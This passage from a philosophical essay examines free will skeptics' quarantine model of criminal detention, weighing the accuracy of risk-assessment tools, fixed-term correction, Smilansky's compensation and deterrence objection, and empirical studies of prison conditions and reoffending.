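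Current tools are somewhat less accurate than the imaginary test. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) reviews 102 studies of four widely used tools. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, scores offenders on characteristics associated with later violence. Across the studies suitable for pooling, it flagged 62 percent of the people who reoffended and 30 percent of those who didn't. The recent reconviction rates that the review found for violent offenders ranged from 13 percent over four years in Austria to 21 percent over six years in Germany. At those rates, only 23 to 35 percent of flagged offenders would be reconvicted of a violent crime. For a tool that predicts sexual offences, the figure was between 6 and 33 percent.

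Some of the others may have attacked people without being caught, so these figures probably understate how often the tool is right. A state that detained everyone the tool flagged would still probably lock up many people who would have hurt nobody.

The tool looks better at identifying people who are safe to release, where it offers a useful but modest improvement over releasing everyone. Between 87 and 92 percent of the people it doesn't flag would avoid reconviction for violence. If only 13 percent of all violent offenders are reconvicted, the figure is 92 percent, compared with 87 percent if the state released everyone.

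Other reviews measure accuracy by the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. On this measure, a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in sixteen independent studies with more than 500 people each. All but two of the studies had a high risk of bias. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covered 36 tools and more than 10,000 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. It described the tools' performance as "mixed", as quoted in Palo Alto University's *Exploring Tools to Evaluate Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatric Contexts*.

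Machine learning hasn't yet solved the problem of predicting violence. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 models with scores from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.98, nearly perfect. Only three of the 38 studies tested a model on a separate group of people, so some of the best scores may reflect chance patterns in the data used to build the models. The reviewers conclude that current models have "poor clinical utility". *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* mentions a "glass ceiling" on how well any violence assessment has performed. Better methods may exceed it, so skeptics shouldn't rest the presumption of harmlessness entirely on poor prediction.

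### Does uncertainty break the analogy with disease?

Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2023), in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, think these errors undermine the comparison with quarantine. Doctors can often determine with near certainty whether a patient is still infectious, but courts have no test for how long to hold an offender. Farina and colleagues expect Pereboom to reply that self-defence justifies acting on statistical predictions. They think this would really be a utilitarian argument, since it accepts detaining some harmless people for greater overall safety.

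Acting on a probability doesn't make someone a utilitarian. If you have tied up an intruder who tried to kill you, you may keep him tied up even though there is some chance that he has changed his mind. But the proportion of harmless people detained matters. If the state detains a hundred offenders and 35 of them would have been reconvicted, it may be detaining nearly two harmless people for each dangerous one. It is hard to see how detaining the harmless ones could be self-defence, because they aren't going to attack anybody. Caruso's conflict resolution principle also requires that the individual pose a threat.

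Counting any risk as a threat would justify too much detention, since everyone poses some risk. More plausibly, people who have committed serious violence have given others good reason to fear them, and so have a weaker complaint if the fear turns out to be mistaken. This helps to justify detaining Cole on imperfect evidence, but not detaining a man whom a tool flags because of his age, his childhood or his brain.

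Farina and colleagues overstate how certain quarantine is, since it also confines some healthy people, but those people can go home when the incubation period ends. If the state is wrong that an offender is dangerous, it may not find out for decades, because he can't show while detained that he would have been harmless outside. If officials release a man who then kills someone, the public will hear about it.

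### Detention without an end date

Corrado says that quarantine means "a complete and unlimited surrender of autonomy to the state", because a detainee who remains dangerous after treatment may never get out. Caruso accepts that a few people would stay in detention for life, but he denies that this is an unlimited surrender. Under his proposal, detainees would keep some rights, and detention would last at most around twenty years, with extensions only in exceptional cases. If the state couldn't prove at a regular review that it still needed to hold someone, it would have to release him. A board of psychologists and other professionals could advise the judge or parole board and suggest treatment.

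Caruso's model for the maximum term is Norway, where Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in 2011 and received the longest available sentence, 21 years. Caruso explains that if Breivik is still dangerous when the sentence ends, the state can add five years, and that it could conceivably do this repeatedly. Caruso asks what a retributivist would do differently. One option is life without parole, which rules out release from the start. Another is a sentence with parole, but a parole board could keep refusing to release Breivik.

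This answer works well for Breivik, since most retributivists would imprison him for life anyway. It works less well for Cole. A retributivist who thinks Cole deserves ten years has to release him after ten, even if he is still dangerous. On Caruso's view, the state could hold him for twenty years and then seek to extend his detention. Pereboom and Caruso say they would indefinitely detain mass murderers and serial rapists who can't be rehabilitated, but would only monitor a persistent shoplifter. Cole falls somewhere between these cases, as does a man who breaks someone's nose every few years.

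It is also unclear how much the twenty-year maximum would achieve. The state would have to release Cole if he became safe after five years, and could extend his detention if he was still dangerous enough after twenty. The maximum therefore makes a difference only if an extension requires stronger evidence or a graver danger than ordinary detention does.

A skeptic could give a reason for demanding more after twenty years. If there is a limit to how much Cole would have to sacrifice to avoid stabbing someone, he may have reached it by then, and it may be fair for the public to bear some of the remaining risk. The years he has served would then count in his favour, though not as punishment he deserved. But a state that accepted this would sometimes have to release people who were still dangerous, which Caruso's extensions are meant to avoid.

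The burden of proof may protect detainees more than the maximum term does, depending on what the state has to prove. A flag from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide wouldn't be nearly enough to show that Cole would more likely than not attack someone, but it might be enough at every review for the rest of his life if the state had to show only that he was a high-risk offender.

Much also depends on what evidence counts. Caruso describes, but doesn't endorse, a popular tool called the HCR-20. It covers some things that Cole could change, such as his response to treatment and his plans for release, but also past violence, trouble with employment and traumatic experiences. The beatings Cole suffered as a child could therefore help keep him in detention. A skeptic can say that the state may isolate an infected child even though she is also unlucky. But she may recover, while Cole will always have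 had that childhood. Relying mainly on recent behaviour, as Caruso suggests elsewhere, would be fairer because detainees have some control over it.

The legal scholar Chloë Kennedy objects that parole boards tend to avoid risk and aren't free from prejudice. Caruso shares this concern but hopes that tools for estimating risk will help, since research has found them more accurate than the unaided judgment of psychiatrists and parole boards. These tools may well reduce mistakes, but a cautious board can still use an accurate estimate to justify holding someone who poses little risk.

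### How real systems have used danger

An American case suggests what can happen when courts accept danger as a reason for detention. Corrado describes Michael Jones, who stole a leather jacket and was committed after an insanity plea. Eight years later he was still confined, although the criminal penalty for the theft would have been shorter. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a non-violent property crime could be enough to show that he was dangerous, and that the state could hold him until he recovered his sanity or was no longer a danger to himself or society.

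Jones would almost certainly have gone free under Caruso's principles. Caruso would commit a mentally ill person only if that person posed a real and present threat of substantial harm, and stealing a jacket is poor evidence of that. A single case can't establish how often courts stretch the idea of danger, but this one shows how far they may stretch it if nothing ties the length of detention to the seriousness of the crime.

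The other case, *United States v. Salerno* (1987), involved competent people awaiting trial. The Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed courts to detain such defendants if they were dangerous. William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, said that this detention was regulation, not punishment. Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, thought such laws belonged to a police state.

*The Jurisprudence of Prevention* (1989) argues that the Supreme Court had brought public health methods into criminal law. Courts defer to expert decision-makers and often review a restriction only after it has begun. Caruso, by contrast, would make the state prove its case before it could continue to hold someone.

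*Salerno* is a problem for retributivists too. In principle, American law has long punished only the guilty, but the government avoided that limit by not calling the detention punishment. Corrado concludes that a belief in retribution isn't enough to protect people from preventive detention. If he is right, retributivists need a separate argument against such detention, which skeptics could also use.

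Corrado's more general worry is that a state might adopt the quarantine model's powers without its protections. Caruso replies that any reform can go wrong if a state adopts only half of it. He gives the example of the closure of American mental hospitals from the 1960s onward, after which the government failed to fund the community services meant to replace them. He thinks such failures are no reason to give up on reform.

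That is true, but the example also suggests that a state is likely to adopt longer detention without the rest. A law allowing longer detention costs very little at first, while comfortable buildings, frequent reviews and better childhoods are expensive. A skeptic who took the history of mental hospitals seriously would want the limits and the money in place before the state received any new power to detain people.

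Caruso also compares his model with the present American system. The Brennan Center has estimated that 39 percent of American prisoners, about 576,000 people, are held with little public safety rationale. Most of them are non-violent, lower-level offenders who could receive treatment, community service or probation instead. A state that followed Caruso's principles faithfully would probably detain far fewer people than American states do. This is a strong reason to prefer his model to the present system, but Corrado doesn't defend the present system either.

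### Correction for a fixed term

Corrado's alternative gives up retribution but keeps the methods of punishment, including the limits he traces to Beccaria. The law would set minimum and maximum terms. Sentences would be much shorter than American ones, though repeat offenders would get longer sentences than first offenders. He calls this "correction" and would use it only for people who can obey the law. He would still allow preventive measures for dangerous people who can't.

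Conditions would be deliberately harsh. In a passage Lemos quotes, Corrado likens correction to boxing rather than surgery. A surgeon would avoid cutting the patient if something gentler worked as well, but boxing without blows wouldn't be boxing, and correction likewise depends on being unpleasant. In *Fichte and Psychopathy* (2019), Corrado says that correction aims to lead offenders to abandon the motives that resulted in the crime. They go free when the term ends, whether or not they have changed. Corrado thinks this respects them more than making them satisfy a psychologist before they can leave.

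Corrado claims that the offender benefits by being warned about what will happen if he offends again, and by avoiding indefinite detention. But the second benefit comes from the fixed term, not from the harsh conditions. Cole would be better off still serving a fixed term in a comfortable building. Corrado's defence starts from an assumption he borrows from the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, that anyone who breaks the law deserves to become an outlaw, which in modern terms means being subject to preventive detention. This is a strange starting point for a skeptic. If offenders don't deserve to be outlaws, sparing them this doesn't give the state permission to treat them harshly.

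Harsh conditions might still be justified if they changed offenders more effectively than anything gentler. Pereboom and Caruso cite some evidence from a gentler programme in Vermont, in which offenders described their crimes to a group and tried to identify the distorted thinking behind them. Fourteen of 28 participants later faced new charges, compared with 68 of 96 offenders who hadn't taken part. The numbers are small, and the participants may already have been keener to change. But Corrado would need evidence at least as good that harsh treatment works better.

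Corrado's main argument is that informed, rational people would rather live under correction than under quarantine, because correction gives the state less power. Lemos objects that quarantine would detain a larger number of dangerous people, and that most of us are unlikely ever to be detained. People the state detained by mistake would live comfortably, and Lemos expects they would soon be released. Judges and juries make mistakes under any system, and under correction an innocent person would have to serve the whole of a harsh sentence. To reduce abuse of quarantine, Lemos would let health professionals who are independent of the state decide who is dangerous.

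Lemos is right that it isn't obvious that rational people would choose correction, particularly if they thought they might be convicted by mistake. But he is too confident about how quarantine would treat harmless people. The imaginary test flagged more than a quarter of the population when only 5 percent would be violent, so if the state screened everyone, a harmless person would have a substantial chance of being flagged. A mistaken detention could also be long, because the same test could easily flag the person again at the next review. Independent professionals would be harder for a government to corrupt, but they would have to use the same tools.

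Lemos thinks Corrado's worries about quarantine are legitimate, but that Corrado can't justify his protections without desert. Lemos suggests that we might assume people have free will, even though we can't prove it, partly because the assumption supports those protections. The assumption seems unnecessary if, as Hart argued, people have good reason to want control over whether the state detains them. It would also be risky, because assuming that Cole has free will helps to justify punishing him as well as releasing him on time.

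A fixed term is hardest to defend when the offender is clearly still dangerous. According to Lemos, Corrado would let the state detain a competent person who had committed no crime if he showed a clear intention to harm others. Suppose Cole finishes his term and tells the guards he is going to stab someone. It would be odd if the state could detain a person with no past crime who said this but had to let Cole go. Corrado could allow a new detention based on Cole's present intention rather than his old crime. But then the fixed term wouldn't guarantee Cole's release, and Corrado would also have to say how long the state could hold him if he never changed his mind.

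## Compensating detainees and keeping deterrence

Free will skeptics think Cole doesn't deserve to lose the time he spends in detention, however long the state holds him. Saul Smilansky argues that they would have to compensate him for it, and that doing so would make their approach fail. He first made the argument in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), against people who think determinism rules out free will and desert. He says they are committed to "funishment", detention pleasant enough to make up for the loss of liberty.

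Kimberly Ferzan, who found the argument convincing, summarised it in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. No offender deserves to lose his liberty.
2. The state still has to separate dangerous offenders from everyone else.
3. It does this for other people's benefit, and justice requires it to compensate anyone on whom it imposes an undeserved loss for other people's benefit.
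4. Losing years of liberty is a very great loss, so the compensation must be very great too.
5. Detention with that much compensation would deter hardly anyone, and it would tempt some people to commit crimes.
6. Crime would rise, and the state would have to detain more people.
7. So following the skeptics' principles would produce more victims and more undeserved detention, which is bad by those same principles.

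Ferzan supports the third step by pointing out that the state can't simply take your property for its own benefit either. For the fourth, Smilansky imagines places that are as secure as prisons but otherwise like five-star hotels, and says "no effort and no expense should be spared". Law-abiding people would pay for this through their taxes while becoming less safe, and would probably hate offenders more.

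Smilansky calls the argument a practical reductio. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't prove that anyone deserves to suffer. A skeptic could accept every step and conclude that nobody deserves punishment, but that acting on this belief would have unacceptable consequences. That conclusion would still seriously undermine Pereboom and Caruso's position, because they think society could give up retribution and be better off.

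### Whether the state owes compensation

We don't owe compensation for every harm we do. Smilansky has himself suggested that the duty to compensate arises when we harm people illegitimately, and he gives self-defence as an example of legitimate harm. Pereboom and Caruso justify detention as self-defence. If they are right, the state may owe Cole no more for detaining him than you would owe an intruder for tying him up in self-defence.

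This works best if Cole is liable to detention, as McMahan's theory would probably imply. It works less well for a psychotic man or an infected child, who would keep a claim to compensation if the state may detain them only as the lesser evil. People who would never have hurt anyone seem to have an even stronger claim, but the state can't tell which detainees they are. If most of the people it detains as dangerous would have been harmless, it must either compensate some people who aren't owed anything or deny compensation to many who are owed it.

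Pereboom also strengthens the case for compensation by granting that harming offenders may be "in an important sense unjust because undeserved", and that this should concern us, although he thinks limited harm is still justified. If some injustice remains, the state should arguably try to make up for it.

Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, argues that treatment can be unjust in this way even if nobody ever deserves anything, which a skeptic might deny. He holds that desert is a reason to depart from a moral baseline of treating everyone as innocent. If no one can become guilty, everyone stays at that baseline, and it is unjust to treat them as guilty.

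This is a good reply, but it shows only that the state needs some reason other than guilt for detaining Cole, not how much of his loss the state has to compensate. The man Cole stabbed, children who grow up poor and people who fall ill don't deserve their losses either, and no state fully compensates all of them. Cole has a special claim because the state itself imposes his loss, but it isn't obvious that his claim should come before all the others.

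Levy (2012), in *Skepticism and Sanction*, denies that skeptics owe offenders full compensation, and argues that even full compensation would cost far less than Smilansky thinks. He adds that the system skeptics favour might cost much less overall than the present one. This is plausible if the state stops imprisoning people who pose little danger, since the savings could pay for better conditions for those it still detains. But a cheap form of compensation will weaken deterrence as much as an expensive one if offenders value them equally.

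Smilansky may have a similar problem. He also thinks the arguments against basic desert are strong and that punishment involves a deep injustice. But he would keep harsh punishment, and the belief in desert that supports it, because he fears what would happen without them. If undeserved loss calls for generous compensation, the prisoners in his system have a claim to it too. He could say that they deserve their sentences in a weaker, compatibilist sense. That might reduce what the state owes them, but if the injustice is deep, it is hard to see how the state could owe them nothing.

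### What people in quarantine receive

If the state owes full compensation to everyone it detains through no fault of their own, it owes it to people in quarantine. In *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred*, Holm (2020) thinks the state has a duty to compensate them even when the quarantine is justified and well run. Being justified in imposing a loss doesn't entitle the state to ignore it afterwards. People who harm others have a duty to make up for the harm, and a compensation scheme doesn't usually stop the state from protecting the public. Compensation also has a practical purpose, since people who expect to lose their jobs are more likely to evade quarantine.

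Some governments do compensate people for quarantine. After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a serious respiratory disease, Ontario gave quarantined employees the right to take unpaid leave and return to their jobs. A Canadian federal programme paid quarantined full-time workers 400 Canadian dollars a week and part-time workers 200, up to a total of 6,000. During an outbreak of a related disease in 2015, South Korea provided food and other necessities, and later paid people for lost income according to family size. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* describes a later scheme that also covered small businesses. Holm found that such schemes were uncommon, and that most didn't compensate people adequately.

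Conditions matter as well as money. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* recommends psychological support for people in quarantine, and says the state should make their captivity easier in ways that go beyond the usual standard of hospital care. So people who write about public health ethics accept something like Smilansky's third step. But the schemes mostly replace wages and protect jobs, and none is designed to make confinement as good as freedom.

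A skeptic could support similar help for Cole, such as payments to his family and a place to live when he gets out. But at the full-time Canadian rate, ten years of detention would come to about 208,000 dollars. A payment that is modest for two weeks could become a temptation over ten years, at least for someone with very little.

Vilhauer, in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, argues that quarantine can create the same temptation. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some commentators proposed paying people a substantial sum to stay in quarantine, partly to encourage medical workers to travel to the worst-affected countries. Vilhauer points out that high enough payments might also have led people to expose themselves to Ebola if they were very poor, or if they were very old and wanted to leave something to their great-grandchildren. He calls quarantine that is too pleasant to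 be effective "circustine".

So funishment is a problem for anyone who wants to treat blameless detainees generously, whether or not they reject free will, because other people might want the same treatment. But Vilhauer thinks the problem is worse for prisons. Fear of Ebola would keep most people away from even a very comfortable quarantine, while someone who doesn't mind committing a violent crime has only the prison to fear.

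### How much deterrence compensation removes

Suppose a man considering a crime has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and detention would be a loss to him of 100 units. His expected loss is 20 percent of 100, or 20. If the state gives detainees compensation that he values at 40, his loss from detention falls to 60 and his expected loss falls to 12. The state can bring the expected loss back to 20 by raising the chance of capture to one in three. The table shows what happens at other levels of compensation.

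| Compensation | Remaining loss | Expected cost at a 20 percent chance of capture | Chance of capture that restores a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 percent |
| 40 | 60 | 12 | 33 percent |
| 60 | 40 | 8 | 50 percent |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 100 percent |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | None |

Better policing can offset the deterrence lost through moderate compensation. Once compensation goes above 80, the police can't restore the original deterrent even if they catch everyone. At 100, being caught leaves the man no worse off. Beyond that, better policing would make the crime more attractive. Smilansky's fifth step is therefore very plausible if skeptics owe full compensation, and much less plausible if they owe only part of it.

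Full compensation would also overcompensate people who mind detention less than most. A building comfortable enough to compensate someone with a family, a good job and a house would be a large improvement for a man who sleeps on the street, so he would gain by being caught. To avoid tempting him, the state would have to keep compensation well below what the average detainee had lost, or make sure he already had somewhere decent to live.

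The example leaves out some harms of being caught that comfort doesn't remove, such as shame and losing the trust of one's friends. It also assumes that would-be offenders know about the compensation and value it fully. Deterrence depends on what people expect before a crime, so benefits they don't anticipate can compensate detainees without weakening it. Help finding a job after release might be worth a lot to Cole, but it probably won't occur to someone about to pull a knife in a bar. Skeptics therefore have some reason to favour this sort of compensation over opulent entertainment.

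### Two-star hotels

Pereboom's reply to the original argument was that skeptics don't need to provide five-star hotels. Less luxurious buildings, with programmes to help offenders change and return to society, would be enough. In 2017 Smilansky answered that Pereboom had missed a key part of the argument, because even moving towards funishment would considerably weaken deterrence. He thought two-star accommodation wouldn't deter people adequately either, and that the state would need harsher conditions, justified by retribution.

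Smilansky is right that compensation weakens deterrence well before detention reaches the standard of a five-star hotel. In the table, compensation of 40 removes two-fifths of the deterrent. But a weaker deterrent can still be adequate. The skeptics' view would defeat itself only if the extra crime did more harm than the skeptics prevented by treating offenders better and spending more on prevention. To show this, Smilansky needs evidence about how people respond to milder conditions.

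Smilansky might object to settling the matter by adding up harms. On Vilhauer's reading, the second part of his argument is that skeptics who do this can no longer explain why punishment seemed unjust to them. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky calls this approach a "betrayal" of their insight that everyone is innocent. But skeptics can care about consequences without thinking nothing else matters. They can hold that undeserved detention is a serious injustice and still refuse a full remedy if it would lead to many more stabbings.

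Smilansky's strongest examples are people who have a reason to commit only one crime, such as relatives who kill for an inheritance. Pereboom thinks a credible threat to take the money away would deter them. This is a good answer because it removes the motive and takes from the killer only what he gained by the crime, so even Caruso might be able to accept it.

Other crimes have no profit to take away. In 2004 Vitaly Kaloev, a Russian architect, killed an air traffic controller whom he blamed for the plane crash that had killed his family. A fine would hardly have stopped him, and a long prison sentence probably wouldn't have either. His case therefore doesn't clearly favour harsh punishment, but it does suggest that financial penalties won't replace prison for every killer who is unlikely to kill again.

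Pereboom also appeals to experience, saying that Norwegian prisons are the equivalent of two-star hotels and that Norway and similar countries have much less crime and reoffending than the United States. He accepts that the reasons are complex. Norway is richer and more equal, for example, and the usual reoffending figures measure different things. Norway's well-known rate of about 20 percent counts people who received a new sentence within two years of leaving prison, while an American rate of 68 percent often compared with it counts people arrested within three years. The comparison makes it hard to believe that comfortable prisons inevitably lead to disaster, but it doesn't show how much deterrence they give up.

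### Certainty and severity

Better policing can compensate for milder detention only if people respond to the chance of being caught. Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that they do, and found much stronger evidence for this than for the deterrent effect of harsher penalties. It found little evidence that making long sentences even longer deterred enough crime to justify the cost. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dölling et al., 2009) combined 700 studies. The results varied a great deal with the research methods and the offences studied, but the likelihood of punishment again had a more consistent effect than its severity. Deterrence also seemed to work better for minor offences than for homicide.

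This suggests that the table overstates how much compensation weakens deterrence. In the table, a 10 percent cut in the penalty weakens deterrence as much as a 10 percent cut in the chance of capture. If people respond more to the chance of capture than to the penalty, the state wouldn't have to raise that chance to one in three to offset compensation of 40.

But studies of severity mostly compare long sentences with longer ones. A man who doesn't care whether he gets ten years in prison or fifteen may care very much whether he is sent to a prison or a comfortable hotel. People fear being caught partly because of what happens next, so Nagin's conclusion gives no reason to think that certain capture would deter anyone if nothing bad followed.

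Some of the best-known evidence for the short sentences that Pereboom favours comes from a probation programme in Hawaii, in which people who failed a drug test or missed an appointment went to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) tested it in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* by randomly assigning about 500 people to the programme or to ordinary probation. Within a year, the police had arrested 21 percent of the people in the programme for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation.

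Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tried the programme in four other places with more than 1,500 people and reported no significant overall difference in arrests (*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2016). The Hawaiian result may have depended on an unusually committed judge or on something else about Hawaii. Pereboom can still say that short sentences often work as well as long ones, but he shouldn't count on short sentences to replace most of the deterrence that harsh prisons provide.

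### Italy's collective pardon

An Italian law provides some of the best evidence that the length of a sentence matters for deterrence. In July 2006, to relieve overcrowding, the Italian parliament pardoned most prisoners who had less than three years left to serve. About 22,000 people, more than a third of all prisoners, soon went free. Any of them who committed another serious enough crime within five years would have to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two men with the same record and the same original sentence could therefore face quite different punishments for the same new crime, depending on when they had started the original sentence.

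*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova 2009) compared such people over the first seven months. Each extra month of remaining sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, so a man who faced an extra year was about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend. Smilansky can fairly use this against anyone who thinks severity makes no difference. However, these people had just been in prison and knew exactly how long they would go back for, while people who have never been there may have a much vaguer idea of the penalty. The men with longer remaining sentences had also spent less time in prison, which may have affected their later behaviour.

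In *Incarceration and Incapacitation* (2013), Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael used the same pardon to study incapacitation. They found that crime rose abruptly when the prisoners left, and estimated that each released prisoner accounted for more than a dozen reported crimes a year, mostly thefts. The increase was smaller in areas that had imprisoned a larger share of their people, presumably because more of their prisoners posed little risk.

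This helps skeptics in one way, because a comfortable prison keeps detainees from stealing outside it as well as a miserable one does. Smilansky's argument concerns only the crime that prison prevents by being unpleasant. But Caruso and Pereboom wouldn't detain most thieves. A state that followed them would lose much of the protection that Buonanno and Raphael measured, and would have to replace it with monitoring, better policing or help for the people it no longer locked up.

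### Harsh and mild prisons

Two studies found no evidence that harsh prison conditions discourage reoffending. In *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), Keith Chen and Jesse Shapiro studied American federal prisoners, who are assigned to security levels by a score. Prisoners just above a cutoff were very similar to those just below it but lived in harsher conditions. They were no less likely to reoffend after release, and may have been more likely to. In *Prison Conditions and Recidivism* (2011), Drago and colleagues studied the pardoned Italians. Overcrowding and deaths in a prison didn't make its former inmates less likely to reoffend, and people from more isolated prisons were more likely to.

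In *Leave the Door Open?* (2022), Giovanni Mastrobuoni and Daniele Terlizzese studied a prison closer to what Caruso has in mind. At Bollate, near Milan, prisoners can leave their cells during the day, and many of them work or study. Some were there mainly because other prisons were too full, which made it easier to separate the prison's effect from differences in the kind of people it selected. Spending a year at Bollate instead of an ordinary Italian prison reduced reoffending by roughly 6 percentage points.

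A prison like Bollate might well make Cole less dangerous than a harsh one would. But Smilansky is mainly worried about people who have never been in prison, and very few studies measure how they respond to prison conditions. Lawrence Katz, Steven Levitt and Ellen Shustorovich tried to do this in *Prison Conditions, Capital Punishment, and Deterrence* (2003) by comparing American states from 1950 to 1990, using the death rate among prisoners as a rough measure of how bad the prisons were. Crime rates tended to be lower when the death rate among prisoners was higher.

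This supports Smilansky, and skeptics shouldn't ignore it because they prefer the findings of other studies. But it is weak evidence about funishment. Death rates are a crude measure of how unpleasant a prison is, and a state whose prisons became more dangerous may have changed in other ways too. Even if fear of dying in prison deters people, hardly anyone would defend keeping prisons deadly, and making them safe isn't the same as making them comfortable.

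### Norway and rehabilitation

Comparing similar Norwegians who did and didn't go to prison is a better test of Norwegian prisons than comparing Norway with the United States. Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*. Norwegian courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges send people to prison more often than others, so whether a defendant went to prison depended partly on which judge he got.

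For people whose sentence depended on the judge in this way, going to prison reduced the chance of reoffending within five years by nearly 30 percentage points. The effect lasted well after their release, so incapacitation can't fully explain it. The reduction was concentrated among people who hadn't been working before prison. In prison they were more likely to join programmes that helped them find work, and more of them had jobs afterwards.

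This is impressive, but the study compares prison mostly with things like probation, community service or a fine, not harsh prisons with mild ones. It also gives no evidence about someone like Cole, because every judge would have sent him to prison. And it doesn't test a system without punishment, since Norwegian judges impose prison sentences as punishment. These sentences are usually for fixed terms, which for most prisoners last less than a year.

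None of the countries in these studies has tried telling offenders that nobody deserves to suffer, detaining only the dangerous ones, and compensating them for their detention. Knowing that a court will publicly condemn them may be part of what deters people. If so, a state that stopped condemning offenders might lose some deterrence even if it left its prisons unchanged, and a study of comfortable prisons wouldn't detect that loss.

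Reviews that cover more countries find much smaller effects than the Norwegian study did. Damon Petrich and colleagues (2021), in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, combined 116 studies and found that prison had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with sanctions outside prison. Charles Loeffler and Nagin (2022), in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, concentrated on studies that used random assignment to judges or something similar, most of which found little effect. The studies in which prison reduced reoffending mostly came from places that emphasised rehabilitation, and those in which it increased reoffending came from places that didn't.

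So on average a stay in prison doesn't seem to frighten people out of reoffending. If so, skeptics would lose little special deterrence by making prisons less harsh. It is less clear how much they can gain from rehabilitation. Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, combined 29 randomised trials with more than 9,000 participants in total. Psychological programmes reduced the odds of reoffending by 28 percent. When the researchers left out the smaller studies, the reduction fell to 13 percent and could have been due to chance.

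More recent work on education is encouraging. In *"Something Works" in U.S. Jails*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in Flint, Michigan, that offered classes to everyone in the county jail. Court delays that had little to do with the detainees themselves kept some of them in jail longer, which gave them more time in the programme. More time in the programme reduced misconduct in the jail and reoffending afterwards. But this was one jail with an enthusiastic sheriff, and most people spend much less time in jail than Cole would spend in detention.

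### Improving conditions gradually

Nobody knows how comfortable prisons can become before crime rises. Vilhauer would therefore have the state reduce poverty and inequality quickly and improve prisons slightly more slowly, while paying for a lot of research into where deterrence starts to weaken. If the state got close to that point, it would slow or stop the prison improvements.

This is a sensible way to manage the risk, and it would probably prevent anything like the collapse Smilansky describes. It suits Vilhauer because he thinks offenders would consent to conditions that deter people just enough. Caruso can't adopt it so easily, because his principle of least infringement rules out keeping prisons unpleasant to deter people. If crime rose, he would have to keep improving the prisons and look for other ways to reduce it.

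Suppose, in the earlier example, that the police can raise the chance of capture only from 20 to 25 percent. That increase would offset compensation of up to 20. Vilhauer could accept that limit and leave the detainee with a loss of 80. If Caruso thinks the state owes the detainee 40, he has to accept that the expected cost will fall from 20 to 15 and that crime will probably rise somewhat, unless better schools, jobs or treatment can prevent it.

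## Respect for offenders and victims

Some critics would object to the skeptics' approach even if every prison were comfortable. Suppose Cole lives in a pleasant building where the staff are kind, nobody blames him for the stabbings, and psychologists assess him every few months to see whether he is safe yet. He might still feel that they see him as a dangerous animal.

P. F. Strawson gave this complaint its best-known form in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We normally respond to the attitudes other people show us. We resent an insult, feel grateful for a kindness and may forgive someone who apologises. Strawson thought these "reactive attitudes" are part of being involved with another person. When someone is severely mentally ill, we largely suspend them and take what he called the objective attitude. We then see the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained" (quoted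 in Elzein 2025, *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity*). He doubted that we could take this attitude to everyone, and thought it would be bad if we did.

Herbert Morris, who defended a right to punishment, compared two ways of controlling behaviour. Under a system of punishment, people know the rules and choose whether to break them, and the state respects that choice by attaching a penalty to it. Under therapy, a crime is a symptom, and the state does whatever will cure it. Morris thought therapy reduces people to the status of animals, and that its logic leads to changing them against their will. According to the Pomona College lecture notes *The right to punishment*, he derived the right to punishment from a right to be treated as a person. He considered that right absolute, and thought denying it meant denying every other right.

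The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, worried more about where treatment would stop. He argued that only desert connects punishment with justice. If Cole's sentence is a cure, we can ask only whether it works, and nobody can call it unjust. It also has no fixed end, because Cole goes home only when the experts say he is better. Ordinary people can judge whether a penalty is deserved, but not whether a therapy has succeeded. Lewis pointed out that English juries once refused to convict when penalties were too savage. He thought a greedy tyrant might be easier to live under than people who "torment us for our own good", because greed is sometimes satisfied, while people acting with a clear conscience don't tire.

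Lewis describes Menninger's plan quite accurately, since Menninger would have let experts hold offenders until treatment worked. His objection applies less to Caruso's plan, because the state would have to keep proving that Cole was dangerous. Lewis's main premise also seems false. *Justice without Moral Responsibility?* (2019) tests it on people whom nobody holds responsible. Timothy, a harmless man with severe learning disabilities, enjoys walking around town and talking to people. To calm a mob, the authorities falsely accuse him of a violent attack and shut him in a secure hospital. They don't claim that he deserves it, and he wouldn't deserve it even if he had been the attacker. They still treat him unjustly, by lying about him and by using him to deal with a danger from other people.

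The article makes a similar point about proportion, arguing that a cure can be just or unjust. It would be unjust to lock up a mentally ill woman for life because she shouts in the street, even if nothing milder would stop her. This is true however many people she annoys, because we should compare her loss with the harm to any one of them, not the total. Scottish law already gives such people some protection. An independent tribunal decides on compulsory treatment, experts have to show that the patient poses a significant risk, and the patient can appeal.

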